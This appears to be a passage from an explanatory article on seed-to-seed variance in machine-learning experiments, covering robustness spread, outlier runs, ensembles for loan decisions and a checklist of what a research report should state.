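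In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements of this size and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. The proposed test missed about 30%, with about 5% false alarms. Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90%, but only because they required a difference of two standard deviations, which they chose to match typical published improvements. An ordinary t-test would have required a much smaller difference. The 0.75 threshold is also a convention, and a smaller improvement may be worth having if it has no drawbacks.

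### When the average is a poor guide

Accuracy can be stable across seeds while another property of the same networks varies widely. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. They used a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image's pixels can alter the network's answer. For one size of change, the program succeeded on an average of 54% of the 100 images tested, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because they stopped each run when it reached 99.4% accuracy.

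Test-set noise can't explain the spread in robustness, since independent results on 100 images would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. Seeds that were robust on one half of the images were also robust on the other half, with a correlation of at least 0.97. Robustness therefore behaved quite differently from the accuracy of Jordan's classifiers.

The results were less clear for networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six sizes of change, not much more than test-set noise could produce, and 11.8 points at the sixth. The correlation between halves was as low as 0.31, but with ten seeds, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

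Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. Those improvements were between 2 and 10 points and had no confidence intervals, and Le and Cao call such results unconvincing. Networks trained specifically for robustness may vary less than Le and Cao's, so the comparison shows that the 11 papers needed repeated runs, but not that their improvements were due to chance.

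They also object to choosing the most robust seed, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune and the advantage may not carry over to new data. The objection is sound when the claim is about a method, but a developer making a claim about one network can legitimately choose the best seed if they then test that network on new images. Choosing the best seed would probably have worked on MNIST.

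#### The shape of the distribution

An average and a standard deviation can also hide rare bad runs. Coakley and Gundersen trained image classifiers and forecasting models with 100 seeds per experiment. Of the 122 distributions of scores they examined, 71 were not normal, including 59 of the 94 for forecasting. They counted a run as an outlier if its score fell outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). Forecasting models had an average of 2.8 bad outliers per 100 runs, and image classifiers had an average of 1.0.

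These counts show how often a run is unusual for its model, but not how much worse it is. In one experiment, the forecasting model NLinear had 14 unusually bad runs, yet the errors of all 100 runs were within 0.0023 of one another and averaged 0.451. In another, NLinear had the lowest average error of four models, but its errors spanned a range of 0.061, compared with 0.007 for iTransformer. Someone who could train only once might reasonably prefer iTransformer in that case.

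Jordan's formula can roughly show which spreads in accuracy between runs reflect real differences between networks, although he derived it for two classes. A 56-layer image classifier averaged 67.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test images and 100 classes. Its standard deviation was 1.41 points, but test-set noise would explain only about 0.4, so some runs were probably much worse than others. On a dataset with only 420 test images, several classifiers had a standard deviation of about one point, which test-set noise alone could explain.

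### Fix the seed, average over seeds or report the spread?

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable and requires only one training run. An engineer can find a fault by rerunning the same training, and an auditor can check that a company's model came from the stated data and code. Coakley and Gundersen got matching accuracies for the same seed on different machines by forcing the software to use deterministic operations. When training is as stable as it was for Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers, any seed also gives about the same accuracy. But a repeatable result can still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed, and using seed 42 for both methods still compares only one run of each.

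Averaging the predictions of several networks is the best answer to a complaint from someone affected by a decision. A person who is refused a loan may object that another seed, which nobody had any reason to reject, would have approved it. Suppose the bank approves scores above 0.50, and the applicant's score averages 0.52 over all seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of approval is:

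| Networks averaged | Chance that the applicant is approved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 20 | 99% |

Averaging often improves accuracy too. When Jordan trained without data augmentation, single networks had a mean accuracy of 87.5% and a large ensemble reached 91.2%. However, the bank has to train and run 20 networks, and the decision still depends on which past customers happened to be in the training data, which is just as arbitrary from the applicant's point of view.

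A response that takes less compute is to have a person review the unstable cases. Prastalo and Jablonka, whose chemistry models had stable accuracy but high churn, used one extra retraining to rank the test cases by instability. Reviewing the most unstable 30% would have caught 58 to 100% of the changed classifications, depending on the dataset.

A claim about a training method should include the spread of results across runs, so that other researchers know what to expect when they train the model themselves. A handful of runs is enough for a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which is uncertain by about 35% with five runs and 24% with ten. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If 2% of runs fail badly, there is an 82% chance that ten runs include no such failure, and still a 13% chance with 100 runs.

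A bank could combine these policies by deploying an ensemble with fixed seeds, so that every decision is repeatable, and publishing how much the decisions change when it trains another ensemble.

### What a report should state

- **The claim.** Say whether it concerns one trained network, a method on one training set, or a method on data of that kind.
- **What varied between runs.** List the initial weights, batch order, training data, test examples and search for settings, and say which of them stayed fixed. Say what the seed controlled and whether the hardware was deterministic.
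- **The number of runs and test examples.** Include runs that crashed or that the researchers discarded.
- **The scores.** Give the average, the standard deviation and the worst run, or preferably every score. Say whether a "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error, since with ten runs the first is about three times as large as the second.
- **An interval for the difference between the methods.** Say what the analyst resampled to get it, and whether the runs were paired.
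- **How the researchers chose the seeds.** If they kept the best of 20 runs, they should say so and report its score on data that played no part in the choice.
- **Churn between runs.** A reader can't work out from a stable accuracy how many individual predictions would change.
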